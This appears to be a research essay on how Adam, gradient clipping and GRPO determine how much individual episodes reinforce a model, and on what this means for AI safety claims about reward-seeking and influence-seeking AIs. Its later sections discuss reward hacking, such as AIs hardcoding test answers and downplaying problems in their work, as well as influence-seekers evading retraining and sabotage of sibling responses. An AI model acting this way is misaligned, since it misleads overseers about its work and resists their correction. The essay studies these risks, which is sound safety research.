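*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies this first-order approximation to a plain gradient step on GRPO's loss. For Adam, the update also has to include the rescaling and the momentum. Write ⟨x, y⟩ for the dot product of x and y with each weight's term divided by Adam's denominator, √v̂ + ε. The change is then approximately the sum of three terms:

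- from the episode itself: a (1 − β₁) c A_i ⟨g_i, g_i⟩
- from the other episodes: a (1 − β₁) c Σ A_j ⟨g_i, g_j⟩, summed over every other episode j
- from momentum: a β₁ ⟨g_i, m_(t−1)⟩

Here a = α/(1 − β₁^t) is the learning rate after the bias correction to the first moment, and c is the clipping factor times the loss weight, assumed to be the same for every episode. Weight decay and any penalty for drifting from a reference model add further terms.

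⟨g_i, g_i⟩ is a sum of squares divided by positive numbers, so the episode's own term has the same sign as its advantage if we treat the denominators as fixed and the episode's contribution is a positive multiple of g_i. The second condition can fail when GRPO's limits on probability ratios remove some of the episode's tokens from the gradient.

The total can have either sign. Suppose a network has two weights and a batch has two episodes. One is a correct response with an advantage of +1 and a log-probability gradient of (1, 1), and the other is a wrong response with an advantage of −1 and a gradient of (3, −1). The table shows the change in the correct response's log-probability for three pairs of denominators, leaving out momentum and the common factors.

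| Adam's denominators | From the correct response | From the wrong response | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 and 10 | +1.1 | −2.9 | −1.8 |
| 10 and 1 | +1.1 | +0.7 | +1.8 |

The episodes and advantages are the same in every row. Adam's second moment alone determines whether the correct response becomes more or less likely.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured how one GRPO update changed the likelihood of correct responses in language models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They generated eight responses to each mathematics question and kept only the questions with both right and wrong responses. For each of these questions, they reset the model, made one update on that question and compared the average log-likelihood of the correct responses before and after. For one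 of the models, this average fell on a significant share of the questions.

They repeated the updates with every negative advantage set to zero. The correct responses then gained much more on most questions, and several times as much on many of them, so the updates from wrong responses had been reducing those gains. The smallest gains came on questions where a wrong response was nearly right or had the right answer in the wrong format. But on some questions, the correct responses gained less without the negative advantages, as in the last row of the table. Full training without negative advantages also lowered average performance by 1.3%.

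*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the same test at successive points in the training of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine. Between steps 120 and 140, a single update lowered the likelihood of correct responses on more than half of the questions. In the training run itself, that likelihood had been falling since about step 60 while the reward was still rising. A rising reward therefore does not establish that training made particular successful responses more likely.

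### Three ways to divide one weight change

Even with a complete log, an episode's share of a weight change depends on the convention used to divide the change among episodes. At Adam's first step, each weight moves by the learning rate in the direction of its total gradient. If one episode contributes +3 to a weight's gradient and another contributes −2, the total is +1 and the weight increases by the learning rate.

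| Convention | Episode pushing +3 | Episode pushing −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the rescaling fixed | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| Remove each episode in turn | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| Shapley average | +1.5 | −0.5 | +1 |

Adam's denominator at this step is 1, the size of the total gradient. If we hold it fixed, the pushes are +3 and −2, which add up to the actual movement. This convention is suited to measuring how much each gradient contributed, given the rescaling Adam applied.

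Removing an episode also changes the denominator. Without the first episode, the total would be −2 and the weight would move down by one learning rate instead of up, so that episode made a difference of +2 learning rates. Without the second, the total would be +3 and the weight would still move up by one learning rate, so that episode made no difference. Removal is the right way to estimate what would have happened without an episode, but the differences need not add up to the actual weight change. If both episodes had pushed the weight up, removing either one would have changed nothing, but removing both would have left the weight where it was.

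The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average difference an episode makes across every possible order of adding the episodes. The first episode makes a difference of +1 if it is added first and +2 if it is added second, for an average of +1.5. The second makes a difference of −1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, for an average of −0.5. This convention suits dividing the whole movement among the episodes by a rule that treats them all alike, but it does not describe what would have happened without a particular episode.

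The first step is an extreme case. Later in a long run with the default decay rates, one episode barely affects the second moment, so estimating its immediate effect with the rescaling held fixed gives nearly the same result as removing the episode and recomputing the update. The gap between the two estimates depends on the decay rates. If a weight has a steady gradient and an episode makes a small contribution to it, the episode raises the first moment but also raises the denominator, which cancels a share of the immediate effect equal to (1 − β₂)/(1 − β₁). That share is 1% with the default rates and 50% if β₂ is lowered to 0.95.

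The larger denominator also makes later updates slightly smaller. If the weight's gradient otherwise stays the same, these reductions eventually cancel the episode's entire original contribution. Removing the episode would then not change the weight's final value, even though the episode gets a positive share under the fixed-rescaling convention. This cancellation is mostly absent for weights with noisy gradients because their later updates vary in sign.

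### From TracIn to methods for Adam

Data attribution is the study of how individual training examples affect a trained model. Its simplest measure, leave-one-out influence, requires retraining the model without one example. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that doing this for all n examples takes n + 1 training runs, so researchers usually rely on approximations.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn. At each step that uses an example, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the gradient of the example's loss and the gradient of the loss on a test case, then adds up the results over training. Replacing the test loss with an action's log-probability gives an episode's own term under plain gradient descent. The practical version uses only a few saved checkpoints,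 which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes may make it less accurate.

*LESS* (2024) adapted this approach to Adam for choosing supervised fine-tuning examples. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, LESS replaces the example's gradient with the Adam update computed from that gradient and the stored moments. It then compares this update with the test gradient by cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the length of both vectors, so the score can be used to rank examples but not to measure how far an episode moved a log-probability.

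*In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates Shapley values during training. The method treats Adam's state as fixed at each step so that contributions can be summed over the run. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.999 with the measured effects of single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for estimates that assumed SGD. This strongly supports using Adam's actual rescaling in a one-step calculation, but the test did not cover later effects through momentum.

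On a 124-million-parameter model, a faster approximation of the method kept 95% of the normal training speed and used almost no extra memory, while computing each example's update separately cut the speed to 28% and took 2.5 times the memory. The approximation's scores had a correlation of 0.98 with the full formula's.

### Removing an example from a particular run

*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) distinguishes an example's average effect over many possible training runs from its effect in one specific run. Whether training reinforced a given episode is a question about the specific run, with its actual order of batches.

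Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, estimate this effect for AdamW. Their method, AdamW-influence, estimates how removing an example's gradient from one step would change the weights and both moments through the rest of the run, with the later batches kept the same. They checked it by rerunning the training, leaving out each of 50 examples in turn. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects, which is 1 if both put the examples in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

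| Model and learning rate | AdamW-influence | Same method assuming SGD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁵ | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| GPT-2, 10⁻⁴ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Modelling the right optimizer helped in every case, but the results for the larger model were weak at all but the lowest learning rate. At 2 × 10⁻⁶, close to the rates common in reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.34, even over a run of just 64 steps. The method needs three times the memory and computation of the SGD version, and both grow with the square of the number of weights it follows. For the language models, Deng, Hu and colleagues therefore followed small random samples of the weights, which may have made the estimates worse.

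In smaller image-recognition networks, the errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps left in the run. For examples used very near the end, the estimated order within a batch was almost perfect. Estimates over a few steps are therefore much more trustworthy than estimates over a whole run. None of these experiments used reinforcement learning.

### Attribution when the policy generates its own data

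In reinforcement learning, an episode also affects which episodes the policy generates next. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two ways to measure an episode's effect on the final policy. Both remove the episode from training, but one keeps the later data the same, while the other lets the changed policy collect new data. Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs, even in a problem with two actions and two steps.

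The gap between the two answers shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the policy's probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning on language models uses low learning rates, which should keep the gap small. But these models often give tokens probabilities very close to 0 or 1, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoid the problem by looking at one round of PPO at a time. One of the quantities they trace back to individual training records is the log-probability of a chosen action. In a driving simulation, they studied how an agent learned to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were those in which the agent slowed down and the advantage was positive, or did something else and the advantage was negative. Later, records from similar traffic situations became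 important. So part of an action's reinforcement can come from episodes in which the agent did not take it.

Their method uses TracIn and assumes SGD, although they acknowledge that most training uses Adam and that the scores have no clear interpretation as the effect of removing a record. Even so, dropping records with harmful scores cut the number of training rounds needed to match ordinary PPO by 20% to 67%, while dropping records at random did worse than ordinary training. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) reports that a similar filter improved PPO on language-model reasoning tasks. These gains do not establish that the size of any one score is accurate, because a filter can work if it identifies enough of the harmful episodes.

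*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how removing a record affects training over several rounds, including the data collected later. In a simulated lunar landing, some records looked harmful in the short term but improved the agent in the long run. To test the estimates, the researchers removed groups of records and retrained over two rounds with newly collected data. The rank correlations between predicted and measured effects were 0.19 and 0.22 on two simulated robots, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn.

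Leaving out the effect on later data hardly changed these correlations, so most of the predictable influence came through the weights. But even over two rounds, the better estimates explain little of what happened. The derivation also assumes SGD, but the experiments used Adam. For one episode in a long GRPO run on a large language model, repeating the step without that episode is currently much better supported than calculating a score for its effect on the final model.

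### Signs that an estimate is wrong

With the rescaling held fixed, the shares of all the episodes, momentum, weight decay and any penalty must add up to the change in the master weights, apart from rounding. If they don't, the calculation has probably left something out, such as the clipping factor, the bias correction or tokens that GRPO's limits removed. The effects measured by removing episodes one at a time don't have to add up to the weight change.

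An episode's log-probability can move in the opposite direction from its own term even when nothing is wrong, because the other episodes and momentum may outweigh that term. If it moves against the predicted *total*, there is a problem. The update may have been too large for the first-order approximation, or rounding may have kept it from reaching the served copy. Computing the log-probability with the fp32 master weights as well helps distinguish these causes. If the prediction is right for the master weights but wrong for the served copy, rounding is the likely cause.

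The effect should also last for more than one step. A researcher can check this by training two copies of the model on the same later batches, after an update that included the episode for one copy and omitted it for the other. Because momentum delays most of the episode's effect on the weights, the difference between the copies should usually grow over the first 20 or so steps. If the difference vanishes, later batches may have reversed the effect, or the first measurement may have been noise. Repeating the test from the same saved state can distinguish the two, since a real effect should reappear and then fade in the same way.

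Once the two copies generate their own episodes, random differences in sampling can make them diverge, so a reliable comparison needs several pairs of runs. Comparing the copies after a whole run can also give a different result from comparing them after a single step. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) compared the probabilities of correct responses before and after GRPO training and found that the rarest ones seldom became more likely, even though a single episode usually reinforces unlikely tokens more strongly.

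## Judging claims about AIs that seek reinforcement

Some AI safety researchers worry that training could produce an AI that seeks reward, or its own reinforcement, instead of doing the tasks its developers intended. To judge such a claim, a reader has to know whether the AI would be seeking reward, advantage, weight change or lasting influence on behaviour.

### Reward as a cause of change and reward as a goal

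Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. Reward changes the network, and what the network then pursues depends on the effects of those changes.

One example in the essay is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a bin. This strengthens the robot's routines for recognising trash and picking it up. The robot may later learn what the button does, but this knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened any plan to do so. A robot that cares about picking up trash may even have a reason not to press it, since it could predict that doing so would make it care about the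 button instead and that less trash would then get picked up.

Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for high reward itself. If a robot gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training equally favours seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red objects. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the policy with the most reward, but Turner points out that real systems don't meet the theorems' conditions, because they never try every action.

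Ringer's *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022) describes reward as selection. In the usual setup, a program computes the reward after the episode and uses it to change the weights, so the network never receives the reward. Ringer compares this to breeding the dogs that sit on command, rather than giving a dog biscuits for sitting. In the video game CoinRun, for example, researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right. Training had favoured both "go to the coin" and "go right" because the training levels didn't distinguish them.

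The breeding comparison leaves out the optimizer. A breeder chooses among finished animals, while gradient descent changes a single network by an amount that depends on Adam's state, the learning rate and the other episodes in the batch. Ringer also goes too far in concluding that a model that never sees its reward cannot learn the goal "get more reward". A network can pursue something it never observes if it can infer what would increase it, and a language model can often work out from the prompt how a program will grade its answer.

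Turner's essay originally said that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 Turner withdrew this as a general claim, and the essay now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The two-action example shows why the original claim was too general. A policy that gives an action a probability of 0.1 sometimes takes it by chance. If that action earns a reward, the update raises its probability partly by weakening the computations that favoured the other action, even though those computations also came before the reward.

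### Objections to Turner's argument

The most serious objection is that real rewards seldom match the intended task perfectly. If some of the tests in a programming task contain mistakes, a policy that aims to write correct code fails those tests, while a policy that aims for whatever the tests reward passes them. The second policy gets more reward, so gradient descent tends to favour it. Turner's example of the red object works because the three goals coincide perfectly in training.

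Turner answers that a policy learns only from episodes it generates, so if it never exploits a faulty test, training cannot strengthen the exploit. This is true but less reassuring in large runs. At 256 responses per step, a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand appears about once every four steps.

Language models also differ from the robot because they are trained on text about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in 2022 that the essay had not analysed this case. Since then, Turner has dropped the argument that a network cannot think about reward early enough for training to strengthen such thoughts, and has come to consider reward optimization more likely. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously.

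Another objection is that a network can contain a learning process of its own. Suppose a game has two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the rewarding lever occasionally changes. If the network receives its past rewards as an input, training can produce a network that switches levers after a few failures, even when its weights are frozen. Such a network adjusts its behaviour to get reward, although a simple policy-gradient method trained it. So knowing the training algorithm is not enough to tell what the trained network pursues.

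Turner is still right to reject the claim that reward is a goal by definition. But the prediction that reward will rarely become a goal is less well supported for language models than for the robot.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) says that current AIs routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to tests or downplaying problems in their work. An AI could hardcode answers because it aims for a high score or because training strengthened a narrow habit of doing so, and observing the behaviour does not show which explanation is correct.

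Researchers have started to test for the difference. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note that a model can produce the right outputs for the wrong reasons. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), points out that a model pursuing the grader's judgment and one pursuing the intended objective behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The method fine-tunes a model on synthetic documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, so that the two motives lead to different behaviour. It measures how much the model's behaviour depends on those beliefs, so it tests whether the model is aiming at the score, not whether it is aiming at anything the optimizer does afterwards.

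### Three things an AI might seek

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes a way to predict which motives training will favour. Its basic unit is a "cognitive pattern", a computation inside the AI that influences the AI's actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the actions it favours cause it to. For example, a programming agent's actions might make tests pass, which leads to reward, which then increases the pattern's influence on the deployed model.

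Several kinds of motive could do equally well in such a model. An AI might seek reward for its own sake or as a means to some long-term goal, or it might have a collection of narrow habits that together earn the maximum reward. Simplicity, speed of reasoning and the starting model would then help determine which motive develops. The motives developers intended are at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed, but Mallen does not think this rules them out, because training does not optimize behaviour perfectly.

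Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also by Mallen, divides the AIs that pursue selection, or something close to it, into three main types.

- A seeker of reward on the episode wants a high score for the current episode.
- A seeker of return on the action wants a high total of the rewards that follow the current action.
- A seeker of influence in deployment wants its own patterns to control the model that the developers eventually use, even if that costs reward now.

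The return after step t is

G_t = r_t + γ r_(t+1) + γ² r_(t+2) + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Values below 1 give later rewards less weight. If an episode has a single reward at the end and γ is 1, as is usual for language models, every action has the same return, so training cannot distinguish the first two types.

Agents that seek return and agents that seek the episode's total reward differ when rewards arrive during the episode. Suppose an agent receives 5 at step 1 and 1 at step 3. The episode's total is 6, but the action at step 2 has a return of only 1, because it could not have caused the first reward. Mallen argues that training then favours seekers of return. The algorithm changes the action's probability based on its return, so once the return is known, the total reward adds no information about that change. In causal terms, this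 means that return "screens off" selection from reward.

### What the optimizer adds to each goal

| What the AI seeks | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Reward on the episode | How the trainer scores the episode |
| Return on the action | The rewards after the action |
| A large advantage | The return and the baseline, which in GRPO includes the other responses |
| A large weight change | The advantage, the action's own probability, the other episodes, past gradients, the learning rate and rounding |
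| Influence in deployment | All of these, the rest of the run, and the developers' choice of which model to deploy |

The optimizer has no effect on the first three. An AI seeking reward or return could ignore clipping, Adam and the schedule. Seeking a large advantage is slightly different because in GRPO the advantage also depends on the other responses to the prompt. Mallen mentions AIs that want a high reward relative to other attempts, and suggests that GRPO would favour a response that sabotaged the others. Such sabotage requires some channel between the responses.

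Weight change would be an odd thing to seek, because a large change can follow failure as well as success. A bad result from an unlikely action can move the weights much further than a good result from a likely one, so an AI could cause large weight changes by acting erratically and failing. Mallen writes that an AI might pursue "high reinforcement on each individual action", and the earlier post makes clear that this goal is return.

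Influence in deployment is a more coherent goal, but an AI could not calculate its influence with any precision. Even researchers with full records of a training run can only roughly estimate the lasting effect of one training example. An AI seeking influence would have to rely on rules of thumb, such as assuming that high reward usually strengthens whatever led to it.

An influence-seeker would then act like a reward-seeker most of the time. The two would differ if, for example, developers credibly offered a high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, while an influence-seeker would refuse, because the developers would probably train the behaviour away or not deploy the model. That difference comes from the developers' decisions and would exist with any optimizer.

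The screening-off argument extends beyond return only to quantities that the AI's choice of action can affect. An episode's gradient contribution is closer to selection than its return is, and the update is closer still, but that alone doesn't mean training favours motives aimed at them. The learning rate at a given step multiplies every episode in the batch, whatever the policy did in each, so it doesn't favour one choice over another. An action's own probability, the weights it depends on and any limit applied separately to that action do vary with the choice, so the optimizer could favour one motive over another through them.

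### Whether clipping sets actions against each other

Mallen suggests that clipping advantages or gradients separately for each action could make the incentives of different actions in one episode "subtly misaligned with each other". Unequal returns alone do not cause this misalignment. Mallen notes that, with ordinary discounting, there can still be no incentive at one step to control the decisions made at later steps. The incentives conflict only if clipping changes which outcome is better for one action but not for another.

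Clipping each action's gradient can do this. Suppose an episode contains two actions, one with probability 0.9 and one with probability 0.1, and both get the same advantage. For the rest of the episode, the AI can either play safe, which always gives an advantage of 1, or gamble, which gives 4 half the time and 0 otherwise. As before, the gradient's length at the output scores is √2 × (1 − p) per unit of advantage. The table shows each action's average gradient contribution with a clipping threshold of 1 per action.

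| Action's probability | If the episode plays safe | If the episode gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without clipping, gambling would double the average contribution of both actions compared with taking the safe option. With clipping, gambling still raises the likely action's average contribution, but it lowers the unlikely action's, because clipping cuts that contribution from 5.1 to 1 whenever the gamble succeeds. A computation that acts through the unlikely action would therefore gain more influence by steering the episode towards the safe option.

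Global-norm clipping does not cause this conflict, since it scales every action's contribution to the batch gradient by the same factor. It can still change which outcome training favours. If a successful gamble produced a batch gradient that clipping shrank to 0.4 of its length, gambling would, on average, reinforce both actions only 0.8 times as much as playing safe. Some PPO programs shuffle individual actions into separate small batches, so actions from one episode can get different clipping factors. But most of that variation comes from the other actions in each batch, so it should not consistently favour different outcomes for different actions.

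PPO and GRPO don't clip advantages, as Mallen's remark implies, but they limit each action's probability ratio separately. With an upper limit of 1.2, an action with a probability above 0.83 can never reach the limit, since probabilities cannot exceed 1. In the two-action example with a learning rate of 0.1, an action with probability 0.1 passes the limit on the second update, when its probability is about 1.37 times the original. The limit therefore restricts how much a high return can raise the probability of unlikely actions but doesn't affect likely ones, which could produce the same kind of conflict as in the table.

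This can happen only if the trainer uses the same episodes for more than one update, because the limits have no effect on the first. The rewards must also take more than two values. If an answer is simply right or wrong, an action with a higher chance of being right is always better, with or without a cap. Much current training of language models uses right-or-wrong rewards, so the claim holds in principle but probably does not apply to many of those runs.

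Mallen says in a footnote that if clipping stops an action's probability from changing by more than about 20% per step, extremely high returns bring no extra selection. Training might then favour an AI that seeks influence directly, or one that seeks a bounded function of return, over one that seeks return itself. With a bounded function, a very high return counts for little more than a high one.

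The 20% figure overstates what the ratio limits do. They remove an action's gradient only after its probability has passed the limit. With an advantage of 10, the first update in the two-action example would raise the unlikely action's probability from 0.1 to about 0.4 before the limit took effect. Momentum and the gradients of other actions can also push a probability past the limit. But Jia and colleagues found a weakening link between advantages and probability changes under fixed limits, which gives some support to the idea that returns stop mattering beyond some point.

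Of the two motives in the footnote, valuing a bounded function of return seems more likely, though no experiment has compared the two. An AI that treats all very high returns as about equally good would choose correctly between safety and gambling without knowing anything about its future influence.

### The case that the optimizer hardly matters

A footnote in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* says that reinforcement learning strengthens actions in proportion to the episode's reward. It adds that this is true of simple policy-gradient methods, and that the complexity of more standard ones "doesn't change the picture". There is a good argument for this, though the post doesn't give one.

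Within a step, the optimizer applies the same operations to all episodes, and Adam roughly preserves the ratios between their contributions to the change in any given weight. Between steps, the weight change per unit of advantage varies, but the differences largely average out. Suppose its standard deviation across episodes is as large as its mean. If two behaviours each appear in 10,000 episodes and the variation is random, their total weight changes will typically differ by only about 1.4%.

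The similar scores of models trained with AdamW and SGD cannot show that the optimizer leaves motives unchanged, because the dispute is about motives that earn the same reward.

### The case that it does matter

Averaging removes random differences but not the systematic one that Adam creates in favour of weights whose past gradients were small. This matters for an argument for general motives in Mallen's model. According to that argument, training strengthens a motive such as seeking reward more often than a habit that applies to only one kind of task, because the motive applies to every task.

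Suppose one weight supports a general motive and gets the same gradient at every step, while another supports a narrow habit and gets that gradient once every 100 steps. Under plain gradient descent, the first weight moves 100 times as far as the second. Under Adam, the second weight's root mean square gradient is a tenth of the first's, so each gradient moves it ten times as far, and the first weight moves only ten times as far overall. Adam therefore removes much of the general motive's lead over narrow habits if the two depend on separate weights. If they share weights, Adam scales both by the same denominators, and the effect disappears.

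Adam can also change how quickly a rare way of thinking spreads. Researchers proposed a toy model in 2026 in which each response either reasons about the reward or does not, and the first kind earns more on average. If p is the probability of reasoning about the reward and x is the score that determines it, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), then in the simplest case plain gradient descent changes x at a rate proportional to

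p (1 − p) × (average reward with such reasoning − average reward without it).

When p is very small, growth is very slow. In the full model, reasoning about reward can also transfer between tasks, and the rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training tasks must be for it to become dominant.

The model uses constants for the speed of learning and leaves out Adam. The table shows how the optimizer would change the result for a single task with a constant difference in reward. The table compares the time needed to reach a probability of one half from two starting points.

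| Optimizer | Speed of x is proportional to | Time from p = 0.001, relative to p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | p (1 − p) | 9.4 times as long |
| Adam, when sampling noise dominates the gradient | √(p (1 − p)) | 3.2 times as long |
| Adam, without noise | Constant | 1.5 times as long |

Starting out rare therefore slows a behaviour much less under Adam. This assumes that one weight controls x, that no other behaviour affects that weight's gradient and that the second moment keeps up with changes in the gradient's size. If other behaviours dominate the second moment, the denominator stays about the same as p grows, and the speed is again proportional to p (1 − p). A rare habit of checking one's work would benefit from Adam in the same way, so the effect is not specific to reward-seeking.

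Timing can cause systematic differences too. Mallen describes an AI that is caught and penalised for an exploit early in training. It stops trying anything similar, so it never discovers a subtler version that would have received more reward. A high initial learning rate makes the weight changes from such early penalties larger, while a long warm-up makes them smaller.

Some behaviours may also tend to occur in batches where most episodes have zero advantage. Suppose a model already solves most of its training problems, and exploits work mainly on the few that remain. An exploit would then often be the only success in its group, which gives it a large advantage, while most other groups in the batch would have advantages of zero. If the clipping threshold is low enough to affect every batch, each of the few episodes with a nonzero advantage would supply a larger share of a gradient of fixed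 length. Checking this would require logging which episodes used exploits and the clipping factor at each step.

### Which premises have evidence

The arithmetic that separates advantages from weight changes is well established, and researchers have measured many of its effects in real training runs. There is also good evidence that flawed rewards can lead models to score well without doing the intended task. It is almost self-evident that different motives can produce the same behaviour in training, and CoinRun provides an experimental example.

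The steps from weight changes to motives are conjecture. The argument about Adam and rare gradients requires reward-seeking and narrow habits to depend on different weights in a language model, and no one has shown that they do. The causal argument that training favours motives closer to selection has not been tested directly. Mallen calls the behavioural selection model a simplification that would predict little if motives depended heavily on the order of training. Mallen has since written that the model leaves out the AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might be the main cause of the AI's motives.

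The footnote's claim about complexity is therefore plausible for the question of which broad kinds of motive can earn a high reward, since the optimizer probably does not change that. The claim is unsupported for the question of which of several equally rewarded motives develops. The optimizer could well affect this, because small systematic differences matter most when the motives earn the same reward. Researchers could test this with the comparison of AdamW and SGD suggested earlier for reward hacking, using the method of Højmark and colleagues to measure how strongly each copy responds to beliefs about the grader.

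### Three answers on whether reinforcement is well defined

The advantage can be called reinforcement in the sense of assigned credit, which is close to Williams's use of the word. Two people who apply the same formula to the same rewards will get the same advantage. This sense is enough for most claims about AIs that seek reward or return, because those goals don't involve the optimizer. However, the advantage does not establish that training made the behaviour more likely.

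The amount of reinforcement can also be defined as a change in behaviour relative to a stated counterfactual. The definition has to specify what to remove, whether to recompute the other advantages, which copy of the weights to test and how long after the update to test it. An experiment can then measure the amount, with a margin of error.

Mallen's definition of a pattern's influence is of this kind. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests removing the pattern, for instance by setting some weights to zero, and measuring how far the action probabilities move. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose an action has a probability of 0.6 with the pattern and 0.5 without it. The divergence of the altered model from the original is then 0.020. If training raises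 the probability with the pattern to 0.7 and the probability without it stays at 0.5, the divergence rises to 0.087, so the pattern's influence has more than quadrupled.

Mallen offers this only as an illustration, and it has two weaknesses. The divergence has no sign, so a pattern that makes an action less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. And if either of two patterns would be enough to produce an action, removing just one changes nothing, so both get an influence of zero even though together they determine what the AI does. Removing episodes from an optimizer step one at a time has the same problem.

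The answer to the third question is no if reinforcement means a single amount that belongs to each episode. This is because an episode's share of an update depends on the convention used to divide the update among episodes, and its effect on the final model depends on later batches.

This third answer is compatible with the other two. It rules out only a number that needs no further specification, and none of Mallen's three types of AI requires one to have a coherent goal. A claim that an AI "seeks reinforcement" can therefore be meaningful, but only if it specifies which quantity the AI seeks. If that quantity is reward or return, evidence about the grader is relevant and the optimizer's settings are not. If it is lasting influence, the claim also needs evidence that the AI will give up reward to keep that influence.
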